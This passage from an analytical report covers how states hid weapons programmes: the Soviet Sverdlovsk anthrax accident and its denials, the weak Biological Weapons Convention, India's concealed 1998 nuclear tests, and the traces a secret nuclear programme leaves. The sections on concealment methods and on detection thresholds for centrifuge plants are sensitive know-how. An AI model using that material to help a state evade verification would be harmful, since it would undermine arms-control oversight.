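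In the 1970s American analysts reportedly came to suspect an institute in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals, because satellite photographs showed tall incinerator stacks, large cold stores, animal pens, sentries and double barbed-wire fences. (This list comes from *Soviet Biological Weapons Sverdlovsk 1979 Accident*, a catalogue entry by Paperless Archives, which sells copies of government files, so it deserves some caution.) The analysts were right, but the same features could have misled them elsewhere. Defensive laboratories also need incinerators and animals, and Zilinskas reports that the more important ones in the defensive programme had high walls topped with broken glass or barbed wire, gates manned by troops, and motion detectors on the windows. The photographs could show that a site was secret and handled dangerous germs, but not that it was breaking a treaty.

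The West also had older leads. During the Second World War, German intelligence officers questioned Soviet prisoners about biological weapons, and in 1945 the Americans captured two of the German specialists, who shared what they had learned. Much of this information was sound, but some was badly wrong. The Germans had placed one suspect institute near Moscow when it was in Saratov, about 750 km away.

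### The Sverdlovsk outbreak

In April and May 1979, people in Sverdlovsk began dying of anthrax. The source was Compound 19, a military plant in the city. According to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, a review of such outbreaks, workers removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and did not replace it, and the machinery then ran for several hours. The review gives the Soviet count as 96 people ill, of whom 66 died. Witnesses put the deaths at about 105, and an early press account, Time's *New report on germ research*, put them in the hundreds. The KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records, so nobody can give a firm total.

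The Soviet government blamed the anthrax outbreak on tainted meat. When the United States raised the matter in 1980, the Soviet news agency TASS replied on 24 March with an article called "A Germ of Lying", in which it accused Washington of stirring up the arms race. The meat explanation was possible, because anthrax was endemic in the area and people can catch it by eating infected animals. But the reported symptoms looked much more like those of anthrax caught by breathing in spores than those of the gut infection caused by eating infected meat. American intelligence analysts quickly rejected the Soviet explanation, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents.

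American officials disagreed about how much the outbreak proved. The State Department's *Intelligence Assessment*, a paper from about March 1980 that the department has since published, gives both views. A committee drawn from several agencies considered other explanations, including an accident in vaccine work, and found none that fitted. It concluded that there was a "high probability" of an active weapons programme at the site. The State Department agreed that the accident had involved biological weapons stocks, but saw too little evidence that the plant was still making them. Its caution was reasonable given the evidence, but made little difference to whether the Soviet Union had broken the treaty, because the deadline for destroying old stocks had passed more than three years before the outbreak.

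Some Western scientists found the Soviet account believable. The best known was Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned against biological weapons. In 1988 Soviet doctors toured the United States with a detailed medical version of the meat story, and Meselson thought it plausible. The US government's accusation about the outbreak was sound, but he had some reason to doubt it. A few years earlier the government had accused the Soviet Union and its allies of spraying toxins, known as "yellow rain", in South-East Asia, and Meselson and others had found that the yellow spots were probably bee droppings.

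The Soviet collapse let outsiders into the city, and Meselson led the team that did the fieldwork. *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (*Science*, 1994) compares the victims' locations with the wind direction. Most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip running from the military plant to the southern edge of the city. Farther south, farm animals had died of anthrax along the same line. The strip ran parallel to a northerly wind that had blown shortly before the outbreak. Bad meat would probably have scattered cases wherever people bought or ate it, and it is very hard to see how it could have produced a strip that began at a military plant and followed the wind. The team concluded that anthrax escaping from the plant had caused the outbreak.

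The evidence was clear, but the team published it 15 years after the deaths, when the Soviet Union no longer existed. The team needed to know where each victim had been, which nobody could learn by satellite.

The accident drew suspicion to only one military plant, in Sverdlovsk, and the civilian institutes went on working. Because of that suspicion, the Soviet authorities soon closed production in Sverdlovsk and moved this work, the most incriminating in the programme, further into the civilian industry, to Biopreparat's plant at Stepnogorsk.

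### The defector and the private protests

Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of Biopreparat's institute in Leningrad, was visiting Paris in late October 1989 when he walked into the British embassy and asked for asylum. British intelligence flew him to England within hours and questioned him at length. Britain shared his account of Biopreparat with the United States. The public did not learn his name until 1994.

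Soviet officials realised what Pasechnik could reveal. Some of their internal papers from the following months survive because Vitaly Katayev, a Central Committee staff member, collected them. Hoffman published eight of them in translation.

On 5 January 1990 the Soviet Foreign Ministry sent 15 people a draft resolution that proposed telling the West that the Sverdlovsk accident was under investigation and offering to exchange some information with the Americans. Five days later the defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected. He wrote that there had been no accident at the military compound, and that an exchange would contradict every earlier claim that the Soviet Union had never had biological weapons. The next day Viktor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister, withdrew the passage as "unfortunate ambiguous wording". Katayev and a colleague complained that Karpov had no right to disclose such information,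 even though he had sent the draft only to other Soviet officials.

On 14 May 1990 the British and American ambassadors in Moscow delivered a joint protest, which they kept private partly to avoid weakening the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. The next day Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member in charge of the arms industry, sent Gorbachev a letter about the programme. Hoffman calls the letter very selective and writes that Soviet officials lied to each other as well as to the world.

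How much Gorbachev knew before this letter is uncertain. Hoffman finds his earlier role unclear, whereas Zilinskas writes that Gorbachev approved a secret order in 1987 to scale the programme back gradually. If Zilinskas is right, Gorbachev at least knew by then that the programme existed.

Two days after Zaikov's letter, the US secretary of state, James Baker, raised the subject with the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, as they drove to see a monastery in Zagorsk, where one of the three military weapons institutes was also located. Baker recalled that Shevardnadze replied that "he didn't think it could be so, but he would check it out". At the end of July officials met in Zaikov's office to draft a fuller answer, and on 1 August Shevardnadze gave it to Baker: "We have no biological weapons."

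Ken Alibek, then deputy director of Biopreparat, later described bringing the Foreign Ministry the written reply to the joint protest. By his account, Karpov told him, "I know that none of what is written here is true." Karpov had proposed some honesty in January but was now passing on the denial. At the time, Gorbachev was signing arms treaties and allowing Soviet newspapers to print what they had never printed before, so anyone who judged the denials of the biological programme by that general openness would have believed them.

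### Visits, admissions and closed doors

After long negotiations, British and American experts visited Soviet biological sites for the first time in January 1991. Their hosts continued to claim that the research was defensive, and the visitors left more suspicious than when they arrived. The Soviet government did not yet admit to an offensive programme.

In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, the president of newly independent Russia, acknowledged that the Soviet Union had run an offensive programme in breach of the convention, and ordered it to end. Alibek defected that autumn. He had once headed the Stepnogorsk plant and knew more than Pasechnik about production. In September Russia, Britain and the United States promised in a joint statement to allow visits to biological sites in all three countries, including Russia's military ones.

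This trilateral process failed over the military sites. Visits to other Russian facilities went ahead until 1994 and confirmed what the British and Americans already believed. But Russian negotiators wanted all three countries to agree on definitions and detailed rules before anyone could see the military institutes. They also demanded access to American military medical laboratories overseas. Both demands sounded fair because the agreement rested on equal treatment, but negotiations over them dragged on, and the process had collapsed by 1996. Yeltsin complained that officials were blocking his staff, but he never kept his promise to dismiss the generals who had run the programme.

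Zilinskas wrote in 2016 that the three military institutes were as secret as in Soviet times. Russia has also withdrawn its confession, and its official position since Vladimir Putin came to power has been that the Soviet Union did only defensive research.

Outsiders therefore face much the same problem as in the 1980s. Zilinskas says nobody outside can know whether the institutes have continued to develop weapons. But the US State Department has assessed in its annual compliance reports, including the one for 2025, that Russia has an offensive programme. It publishes little of the evidence, so readers cannot judge whether the department has specific evidence or is reasoning mostly from history and the fact that the institutes are closed to outsiders.

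A recent death shows how easily the old suspicions return. In autumn 2026 an employee of a Russian plague research institute died, and officials gave conflicting accounts of the death, according to the Atlantic Council's *Five things to know about the death at Russia’s anti-plague laboratory* (2026). Political Wire's *U.S. Escalates Pressure On Russia Over Siberia Lab Death* (2026) reported that the United States had warned Russia that withholding details went against its international health obligations. The complaint concerned the risk of an epidemic. Plague occurs naturally in Russia, which gives the country a reason to study it, and a laboratory death alone is not evidence of weapons work.

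### A treaty without inspectors

Britain's original 1969 draft of the convention contained verification measures and a ban on weapons research. American and Soviet negotiators removed both. The United States had already decided that biological weapons had little military value, and the Soviet Union objected to foreign inspectors on its soil. The final treaty allows a member that suspects another of violating it to complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

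Since 1987, members of the Biological Weapons Convention have also sent the UN yearly declarations about their defensive work, but nobody checks the declarations. In its first, the Soviet Union named four anti-plague institutes and one of its roughly 80 anti-plague stations. These places did work on defence, so the declaration was partly true, but it left out the weapons work.

In the 1990s members began negotiating a protocol that would have made declarations compulsory and added site visits. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch determined cheats and would expose commercial and defensive secrets. The Soviet record partly supports this argument, because the hosts in 1991 had a peaceful explanation ready for whatever the visitors saw.

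The Soviet case also suggests that inspections can have an effect before they begin. In November 1986 the Politburo began planning to destroy the biological stockpiles and the equipment for filling weapons, because it expected a coming treaty on chemical weapons to bring foreign visitors. Officials repeatedly postponed the deadline, and advanced research continued. The prospect of visits therefore threatened the stockpiles and filling equipment, which were hardest to pass off as medicine, much more than the research. A modest inspection system might have a similarly uneven effect, but it would still be better than the present arrangement.

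Members returned to the subject in 2022, when they set up a working group on strengthening the convention. The group decides by consensus, so any one country can block a decision. Iran and Russia have raised objections at recent sessions, and in August 2026 the United States questioned the words "legally-binding" in the passages on verification, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of daily reports from the talks.

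By the end of the August session, delegates had agreed formally or informally on 93.5% of the draft report. An inspectorate is further off than that figure suggests, because the text on verification deals with what later discussions might cover, as CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) explains. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

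The group's last scheduled session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026. In a video message that day, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, noted that the convention still provides no way to verify compliance (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026). The group is due to report to a review conference in 2027. Its chairman has warned that if that conference cannot put decisions into effect at once, some may have to wait for the next one, in 2032.

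## Hiding only the final step: India's nuclear tests of 1998

On 11 May 1998 India exploded three nuclear devices under the Thar Desert at Pokhran, in Rajasthan, and two days later it announced that it had carried out two more tests. India had much less to hide than Iraq or the Soviet Union. It had never signed the NPT, it had tested a device in 1974, and experts had assumed ever since that it could explode another whenever it chose. It hid only its decision to test and the five weeks of work that followed.

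Senior American officials learned of the tests from television. Brookings' *The Lost Half Century* (2004), a chapter from the memoirs of Strobe Talbott, then deputy secretary of state, recounts that the head of the State Department's intelligence bureau heard the news from her deputy, who had heard it from CNN. Talbott called the deputy director of central intelligence for details and found that he had not yet heard about the tests.

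### The surprise of 1974

India's first test, on 18 May 1974, used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. India called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion". American agencies had been studying India's nuclear work since at least 1958, but they gave no warning of the test.

The Americans had several leads, which the National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011) sets out. In January 1972, after a series of secret reports that a test was near, State Department analysts wrote that the United States was making only a modest effort to collect intelligence, so an Indian attempt to hide test preparations "may well succeed". That June a Japanese diplomat, Ryohei Murata, told the Americans that India had decided to test and would use the Thar Desert. The Americans discounted this because it was not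 his ministry's official view. In August the intelligence agencies put the chances of an Indian decision to test at "roughly even". Prime Minister Indira Gandhi probably gave her final approval a month later.

In 1973 John Pinajian, an American scientist posted to India, grew suspicious because India's main nuclear research centre would not let him in to run an experiment that the country had already approved. The director who had turned him away was helping to run the bomb project. But American reporting on the subject had already declined, and in January 1974 the embassy in New Delhi judged an early test less likely than in previous years, partly because India's economy was in trouble.

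### The preparations that satellites saw in 1995

Indian leaders came close to testing again several times. *Learning to Think the Unthinkable* (Fair, 2005) describes how Gandhi approved a test in 1982 or 1983 and changed her mind within 24 hours. Fair found no sign that the United States knew. In late 1995, when Narasimha Rao was prime minister, American satellites detected activity at Pokhran.

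The photographs were hard to read. Burr (2013) published emails in which American officials puzzled over cables at the site, which might have been there to carry measurements from a nuclear device. The cables seemed to change shape from one picture to the next, perhaps only because the satellite passed at a different angle. One update described the situation as "clear as mud". One official suggested that what looked like a satellite dish was there because the crew wanted to watch MTV, but it could also have been for encrypted messages.

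Frank Wisner, the American ambassador, showed Rao's principal secretary a satellite photograph of the site and warned that a test would backfire on India. On 15 December the New York Times broke the story, which the State Department had wanted to keep quiet because publicity would make it harder for Rao to back down. President Clinton telephoned Rao, India's foreign minister denied that India had planned a test, and none took place.

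Many observers credited American diplomacy with preventing a test. David Jeremiah, the retired admiral who led the inquiry into the 1998 surprise, also said at a press conference that the United States had "probably averted a test" (CIA, 1998). But the State Department's intelligence bureau concluded in January 1996 that it would be "vintage Rao" to let the scientists prepare without authorising a test, and Burr writes that this is what happened.

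In ThePrint's *Pokhran anniversary*, the Indian editor Shekhar Gupta wonders whether Rao staged the episode to lull the Americans while his scientists finished a more advanced bomb. Gupta has only circumstantial evidence, and Rao always refused to explain himself. Burr's version has better support. If it is correct, Rao would not have ordered the test even without the American protest. The protest also gave India an idea of what American analysts looked for at Pokhran, which is a drawback of almost any use of intelligence in diplomacy.

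In May 1996 the Hindu nationalist Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) took office under Atal Bihari Vajpayee. He authorised tests almost at once but suspended them until a confidence vote, which he lost after less than two weeks in power. American intelligence reportedly noticed the activity at Pokhran but missed the most important fact, that the Indian team had put at least one nuclear device down a shaft. That August, Vajpayee asked Wisner, "What if we start underground tests?" The embassy reported that the BJP would favour a test and that American arguments would not dissuade it.

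### Five weeks of preparation

Vajpayee returned to power on 19 March 1998. Fair dates the decision to test to 8 April, two days after Pakistan launched a new medium-range missile. India had kept Pokhran in a high state of readiness since at least 1995, so less work remained, and years of activity there made a small increase hard to notice.

*Denial and Deception in the Indian Nuclear Test* (Clark, 2021) gives the fullest description of the concealment. Crews worked at night and returned heavy vehicles to their usual places by dawn. They hid the shafts under netting and the cables under sand and plants. Scientists travelled in small groups under false names, supposedly to attend conferences. They wore army fatigues at the site and used code words over the radio. Clark took much of this from press reports, so some of the details may be embellished. But American officials said soon after the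 tests that India had gone to great lengths to hide them, and some analysts thought it had timed the work to gaps in satellite coverage.

Very few people knew about the decision to test. *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests* (Best, 1998) describes a small circle of senior officials and ministers, and Clark writes that even senior members of the cabinet were not in it. Spies therefore had few people from whom they could learn of the plan. Jeremiah called American human intelligence in general "seriously limited".

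Indian leaders meanwhile reassured the United States. On 10 April, two days after the decision, Vajpayee appointed a task force to begin a review of defence policy. Observers expected the review to take years and assumed he would not test before it was finished. On 14 April Bill Richardson, the American ambassador to the UN, came to New Delhi to ask for restraint. Vajpayee pointed to the review and told Richardson not to worry. L. K. Advani, the home minister, said the BJP knew the difference between "campaign rhetoric and the pragmatic demands of governing". Richardson asked Jaswant Singh, another senior BJP figure, not to spoil Clinton's planned visit, and Singh reassured him too.

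American officials whom Fair interviewed in 1999 believed that the Indian government had deliberately misled them. The dates leave little doubt that Vajpayee did, though he may have chosen his words carefully. Karl Inderfurth, an assistant secretary of state who travelled with Richardson, spoke only of "what we took to be expressions of assurances" in an oral history collected by ADST, an association that records diplomats' memories. Jeremiah found some evidence that not all of India's leaders knew about the plan, so other denials may have been sincere and therefore very convincing.

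### The signs in the open

The BJP's election manifesto promised to "exercise the option to induct nuclear weapons", which meant adding them to India's arsenal. It did not mention a test, but Vajpayee had tried to conduct one in 1996. The day after he took office in 1998, he met one of the country's leading nuclear scientists.

A CIA paper of 13 April 1998 nevertheless barely discussed the nuclear issue and suggested that no change in nuclear policy was imminent, according to Richelson's *U.S. Intelligence and the Indian Bomb* (2006). Five days earlier, Vajpayee had decided to test. Around the time of the paper, a State Department official said there might be "nothing new" in India's policy, the Arms Control Association reports in *After BJP Election Win, Leaders Soften Line on Nuclear Weapons*.

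There were reasonable grounds for expecting India not to test. Vajpayee had a reputation as a moderate and led a fragile coalition, and earlier governments had repeatedly prepared to test and then pulled back. A test would also bring sanctions just as the United States was offering closer ties. Specialists at Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, thought India's technical abilities were poor and that its scientists knew it. Forecasts from outside government were no better. Best quotes a respected scholar who wrote after the election that the BJP was unlikely to antagonise the United States "by going openly nuclear".

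Fair thinks the Americans misjudged India's incentives. Indian scientists considered the 1974 device too crude to base a reliable arsenal on, so they wanted more tests. Many also believed they would lose their chance to test after September 1999, when a conference was due to review the new treaty banning all nuclear tests. If Fair is right, American efforts to strengthen the ban gave India a reason to test sooner.

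In Fair's terms, the 1998 tests should have been at most a tactical surprise, not a strategic one. Some officials saw it that way at the time. A Defense Department official told her that the American ambassador in New Delhi had warned that India might test within about a year.

Pakistan had also warned that India was preparing a test. When a reporter raised this at the press conference, Jeremiah replied, "Since about 1974, I think." Pakistan had been giving such warnings for decades and had strong reasons to exaggerate, so this correct warning was easy to ignore.

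### Two inquiries, 24 years apart

The director of central intelligence, George Tenet, gave Jeremiah ten days to find out what had gone wrong. The full report remains classified, but Jeremiah presented the main conclusions on 2 June 1998. He said that analysts and policymakers had assumed the BJP "would behave as we behave". They expected a politician to drop an awkward promise once in office, and could not see why India would give up the economic benefits of good relations. But the BJP was "dead serious", and after its brief spell in power in 1996 it wanted to move fast.

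After India's first test, the US Intelligence Community Staff's *An Examination of the Intelligence Community's Performance Before the Indian Nuclear Test* (1974) had reached conclusions that Richelson calls "strikingly similar" to Jeremiah's.

| Problem | 1974 review | Jeremiah, 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Priority | Low, with no "sense of urgency" | Lower than for "rogue states"; only one analyst regularly assigned |
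| Satellite pictures | Analysts had pictures taken but did not ask the photo interpreters to study them | Agencies collected far more than their staff could read |
| Coordination | Each office assumed that the "other guy" was getting the evidence | Nobody below the top two officials could direct collection across agencies |
| India's intentions | Agencies looked more at what India could do than at what it meant to do | Analysts expected India to share American priorities |

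The 1974 reviewers also criticised the 1972 estimate of "roughly even" odds because they thought its own findings justified odds of 60–40 that India would decide to test.

By January 1975 the agencies had listed the actions taken in response. One recommendation on the list was to make sure that interpreters studied the pictures that analysts requested. According to the Intelligence Community Staff's *Nuclear Proliferation and the Intelligence Community* (1976), the recommendations had little impact, partly because the people who set intelligence priorities were unsure how much the country's leaders cared about the spread of nuclear weapons.

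Some of the resemblance may come from the nature of such inquiries. They will find that almost any surprise involved a subject with too low a priority, since agencies are surprised less often by subjects they watch closely. They then usually recommend giving the subject more attention, which has to be taken from something else. Jeremiah acknowledged this limit when he compared satellites to aircraft carriers, which cannot be everywhere at once.

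Jeremiah wanted agencies to consult outside experts and to have some analysts argue the contrary case. The scholar's forecast suggests that outsiders will help only if they disagree with the analysts. Jeremiah also asked for more and better-trained analysts, and for a manager with authority to coordinate collection. Tenet said of the tests, "We did not get it right. Period," when he accepted the findings.

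### Hidden pictures or unread ones?

Clark presents the tests as a victory for Indian deception. Officials quoted in the Washington Times the day after the first explosions took a similar view. In Gertz's *India blasts take U.S. intelligence by surprise*, one said, "We had zero warning," and another said that American satellites "saw and heard nothing".

A Washington Post report soon complicated this account. According to CBS News' *How Did CIA Miss Nuclear Blasts?*, which relays the report, a satellite picked up clear evidence of test preparations at midnight on Sunday, Washington time, about six hours before the explosions. No analyst responsible for India's nuclear programme was on duty, because nothing unusual had appeared earlier. The analysts saw the pictures on Monday morning, after the tests. Jeremiah said he did not know whether they had been at home asleep, as another report stated.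 Burr also concludes that satellite pictures could have given early warning if anyone had analysed them in time.

Both explanations can be true. By making weeks of pictures look routine, India gave the Americans no reason to keep analysts on duty overnight, so the revealing pictures went unread. India only had to delay recognition until it was too late. Jeremiah, when asked how much of the surprise was an American failure and how much an Indian success, answered, "About equal."

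More staff might have helped, but probably less than the midnight pictures suggest. Jeremiah had ten analysts and three assistants review the evidence for about five days, and with hindsight they could piece together signs that something might be happening. But much of the same activity had gone on at Pokhran since the early 1990s without a test, so a larger team in April 1998 would probably have become suspicious without being sure.

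Popular versions of the story leave out this uncertainty. The Indian website Ritam Digital, for example, writes that the operation had to stay "completely invisible" until the devices went off. In 2018 the story became a Hindi spy film.

The popular story that India drew American satellites away from Pokhran by faking preparations for a ballistic missile launch at Chandipur, on its east coast, is probably wrong. Clark repeats the story, which appeared in an Indian newspaper four days after the first tests, and adds that the satellites reportedly gave Pokhran little or no coverage. Jeremiah said he "wouldn't give too much credence" to the story. An official told Gertz that the United States had watched Pokhran "on a fairly regular basis", and Best likewise describes the coverage as regular but not constant. The midnight pictures are also evidence against the story, because they show that at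 least one satellite was still photographing Pokhran.

### Could a warning have stopped the tests?

On the day of the first explosions, John Pike, an analyst at the Federation of American Scientists, argued that advance warning might have prevented the tests. In *A Major Intelligence Failure*, he wrote that earlier warnings had discouraged other tests. Jeremiah disagreed. He personally believed that the United States could not have dissuaded India, even with good intelligence.

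Jeremiah was probably right. The best precedent for Pike's view was 1995, but Rao may never have intended to test. Even then, Robert Rochlin, a scientist at the American arms control agency, wrote in a draft paper that if Rao had already decided to test, the United States lacked the leverage to change his mind. Rochlin thought it would take all the major powers acting together. In 1998 Vajpayee had decided to test, and many of the officials Fair interviewed also believed that the United States could not have dissuaded him. A warning at midnight would have left only six hours to try.

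The United States had good warning of the tests with which Pakistan soon responded, but could not prevent them. According to Thomas Simons, then the American ambassador to Pakistan, the United States knew almost to the day when Pakistan would be ready to test. Clinton telephoned Nawaz Sharif, the prime minister, at least five times, and the United States offered to restore economic aid and military ties if Pakistan held back. Pakistan tested on 28 May. The comparison with India is imperfect, because India's tests had put Sharif under intense pressure at home to respond. Simons thought that Sharif would probably have lost office if he had refused to test.

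Warning of the Indian tests could still have helped the United States prepare for Pakistan's response. Fair found that American officials had run many exercises on how a war between India and Pakistan might escalate, but none on what to do if India tested. They had no plan for punishing India or reassuring Pakistan, so they had to improvise both. Inderfurth called the surprise a policy failure as well as an intelligence failure, because the manifesto and the BJP's history were warning enough. Officials could have started planning in March, without waiting for satellite evidence from Pokhran.

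## The traces a secret programme leaves

In 1998 India had to hide only about five weeks of work. A state that starts from nothing has to hide years of it, and almost every stage has some signature, an observable trace of the activity. In *Clandestine Stocks and Production of Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005), the US National Academies assessed how well a state could hide each stage. The distance these traces travel ranges from barely outside the building to around the world.

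| Stage | Trace | Who can observe it, and from where |
|---|---|---|
| Mining and milling uranium ore | Pits, waste heaps, processing plants | Anyone with satellite photographs |
| Buying equipment | Orders, shipping and customs records | Suppliers, customs officers, intelligence agencies, private researchers |
| Running a plutonium reactor | Waste heat, steam, cooling water | Satellites |
| Extracting plutonium from spent fuel | Krypton-85, a radioactive gas | Air samplers more than 100 km downwind |
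| Enriching uranium in centrifuges | A gram or less of escaped uranium a year; modest power use | Mostly people in or near the plant |
| Making and storing bombs | Neutrons and gamma rays | Detectors within about 100 metres, if there is no shielding |
| Testing | Seismic waves, radioactive gas and dust | Monitoring stations around the world |

### From the mine to the test

A programme that makes ten significant quantities a year needs 40–80 tons of natural uranium, and the mines and mills are easy to see in satellite images. But a mine is only a weak clue, because many countries mine uranium for peaceful purposes, and Iraq got some of its supply from a fertiliser industry.

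Purchases can reveal more about intent. *Signals in the Noise* describes a two-year project in which the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, and a partner used machine learning to search more than four million public trade records. The software picked out 50 new leads for analysts to check. During this work, the US government added at least ten of the companies and other entities the project had identified to an export-control list. Such a search works best on goods that already look suspicious, so it would probably have missed the rough iron castings that Iraq ordered from European foundries.

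Plutonium production is much more visible than uranium enrichment. A reactor that makes ten significant quantities of plutonium a year gives off about 250 megawatts of heat, as much as a small city, and infrared sensors on satellites can detect it. The National Academies considered it practically impossible to hide plutonium production. But the reactor gives off this heat only once it is running, so until then observers have to recognise the building.

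Workers extract the plutonium by dissolving the spent fuel, which releases krypton-85. Krypton reacts with almost nothing, so a plant can trap it only by extreme measures such as freezing it out of the exhaust. In 1999, an expert group convened by the IAEA calculated that 26 air-sampling stations would be highly likely to detect a secret plant in the parts of the Middle East most likely to hold one, within an area of a million square kilometres.

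The same 26 stations would be nearly useless against centrifuges. The group estimated that a centrifuge plant making 25 kg of highly enriched uranium a year would leak between 0.01 and 1 gram of it. Even at 1 gram, the network would cover only a tiny fraction of the area. These estimates came from well-run commercial plants, and an inexperienced or hurried state might leak much more. (Inspectors who can get inside a building have a far better chance, because they can wipe particles off its surfaces.)

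*Initial Analysis of the Detectability of UO2F2 Aerosols* (Kemp, 2008) proposed looking for the plants that, before enrichment, convert uranium into the gas that centrifuges use. When this gas escapes, it reacts with moisture in the air to form fine particles of uranyl fluoride, which might be easier to detect than anything the centrifuges release. But Kemp could only roughly estimate how much a small plant would release.

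Bomb-making is even harder to detect. The United States assembles its weapons in special cells that can withstand an accidental explosion, but a state that cared less about its workers' safety could use almost any large building. Finished weapons need even less space, and a building the size of a house could hold hundreds.

A nuclear test reveals a secret programme, but only after the state has crossed the capability threshold. The organisation set up to monitor the nuclear test ban combines seismic readings with measurements of sound and radioactivity. It aims to detect at least 90% of one-kiloton explosions, as Allison and Herzog (2025) note in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*. A state with a simple uranium design can skip the test, as the United States did with the type of bomb it dropped on Hiroshima.

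### Why a centrifuge plant is so hard to find

Before centrifuges, the usual way to enrich uranium on a large scale was gaseous diffusion. Compressors push uranium gas through porous barriers, which the lighter molecules pass through slightly more often. Each barrier separates so little that the plant has to recompress the gas through thousands of stages. A centrifuge rotor spins in a vacuum with little friction, so it needs little power to keep going.

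Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units (SWU), which measure how much work a plant does to separate isotopes. Gaseous diffusion takes about 2,500 kilowatt-hours per SWU and modern centrifuges about 50, according to acamedia.info's *Uranium Enrichment*. VERTIC, a verification research group, put North Korea's capacity at 90,900 SWU a year, enough for about 375 kg of weapons-grade uranium, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New enrichment facility in North Korea* (2026). That is roughly 240 SWU per kilogram. A significant quantity, or a bomb's worth, contains 25 kg of uranium-235. That is about 28 kg of uranium at 90% enrichment, which takes about 6,700 SWU to produce.

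| For one significant quantity a year | Gas centrifuge | Gaseous diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per SWU | 50 kWh | 2,500 kWh |
| Energy for 6,700 SWU | 335,000 kWh | 16.75 million kWh |
| Average power over 8,760 hours | about 38 kW | about 1,900 kW |

The centrifuge plant uses about as much electricity as 30 American homes. Using a different method, the National Academies reached a similar figure, estimating that a plant making ten significant quantities a year would use about 300 kW. It would hold some 10,000 centrifuges on 10,000 square metres of floor. Many large commercial buildings also use about 300 kW, and a big AI data centre uses thousands of times more.

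Nearly all of this electricity becomes heat, so a centrifuge plant is also about 50 times harder to detect with an infrared sensor. If the state began with uranium already enriched to 4.5%, about three-quarters of the enrichment work would be done, by Samore's figures, and the secret plant would need only about 10 kW.

The diffusion figure of 2,500 kWh per SWU is probably too low for a small plant, because it comes from very large commercial ones. The American wartime diffusion plant at Oak Ridge enclosed 44 acres under one roof, employed 12,000 people at its peak and by 1945 used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) contrasted it with a centrifuge plant able to make enough enriched uranium for one bomb a year. In a passage reproduced in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025), Kemp wrote that such a plant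 would fit in a school cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator, and might cost as little as $20 million. With its own generator, the plant would not show up in the electricity grid's records.

Centrifuges need far less power than the plant at Tarmiya, where inspectors noticed the huge power supply, so observers have to rely on evidence from construction, purchases and people.

### How much could stay hidden

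The National Academies treated old stocks and new production as separate problems. A country that has made fissile material for decades cannot say exactly how much it made. The United States has 2.8 tons less plutonium than its records imply, equal to 350 significant quantities, because of errors in measurement and record-keeping. In general, the Academies put the uncertainty at no less than 2% for plutonium and 4% for highly enriched uranium.

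A state cannot safely hide an amount as large as the margin of error in the inspectors' estimate. Suppose it has 100 tons of material and inspectors can estimate the total to within 2 tons, with 95% confidence. They accuse the state only if its declaration is more than 2 tons below their estimate. If it hides 0.4 tons, it has a 94% chance of escaping detection, but the chance falls to 50% if it hides the full 2 tons. An honest state would be wrongly accused about 2.5% of the time.

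Using this one-fifth rule, the National Academies judged that Russia and the United States could each confidently hide enough material for several hundred weapons from this kind of accounting. Britain, France and China could hide enough for one or two dozen, and Pakistan, Israel and India enough for one or two at most. The estimates use stocks from about 2004 and leave out the chance that a spy or an intercepted message would reveal the hidden material. The amounts would now be larger for countries that have produced much more material since then.

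South Africa shows how much doubt remains even when a state cooperates. It built six bombs in the 1980s, dismantled them and in 1993 gave the IAEA a full history of the programme. Inspectors recalculated the enrichment plant's output day by day from its records. They found no sign of missing uranium, but could determine the total output only to within about 25 kg, roughly enough for one bomb.

The study was much more optimistic about detecting new production. It concluded that a state taking part in a system of detailed declarations and inspections would be very unlikely to build a complete secret programme undetected. One argument was that in every known case American intelligence had learned of a foreign programme well before it produced a bomb. For example, analysts identified China's enrichment plant at Lanzhou two years before the first Chinese test, though they thought the plant was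 still three years from operating.

This record is less reassuring than it sounds, because "every known case" leaves out any programme that nobody has found. It can also count a case as a success when an agency knew that a country wanted a bomb but not where the uranium was coming from. Iraq counts as a success because the United States had considerable evidence of a build-up and bombed key facilities in 1991, even though it had missed the electromagnetic enrichment programme.

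### What people know and sensors cannot show

The National Academies called human intelligence the surest way to find a hidden store of weapons, which leaves few traces. An insider can also reveal what a site is for, as the Iraqi engineer did for Tarmiya and Vladimir Pasechnik did for the Soviet Union's civilian institutes.

Producing weapons exposes a state to informants more than storing them does, because it takes more people. South Africa's weapons programme reportedly employed about 1,000 people in all, though never more than 300 at once, and by one study's estimate even an experienced state would need at least several hundred. Suppose each person who knows the secret has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of telling an outsider. The chance that nobody talks for ten years is then about 5% if 300 people know and about 74% if 30 do.

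That arithmetic helps explain why the Soviet Union told only about 30 people at its Koltsovo institute what the work was for. In a closed state, the chance that any one person talks may be far below one in 1,000, because someone who wants to talk may have no safe way to reach anybody.

Governments could raise the chance that an insider reports a secret programme. The National Academies discussed laws that would require people to report violations to an international body and protect those who did. A state planning to cheat could screen its staff, but could never be sure of them all. However, the state most likely to cheat is also the least likely to pass or respect such a law.

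Human sources can also mislead. People betray secrets for money or out of conviction, and either motive can lead them to exaggerate. A defector who needs asylum has reason to sound important. Exile groups and rival states may want other countries to act against a government they oppose, as Pakistan did when it kept warning of Indian tests.

An honest source can be wrong as well. Most insiders in a compartmentalised programme know only one part of it and guess at the rest. A truthful report may also go out of date, as Oster's warnings to the Dutch did.

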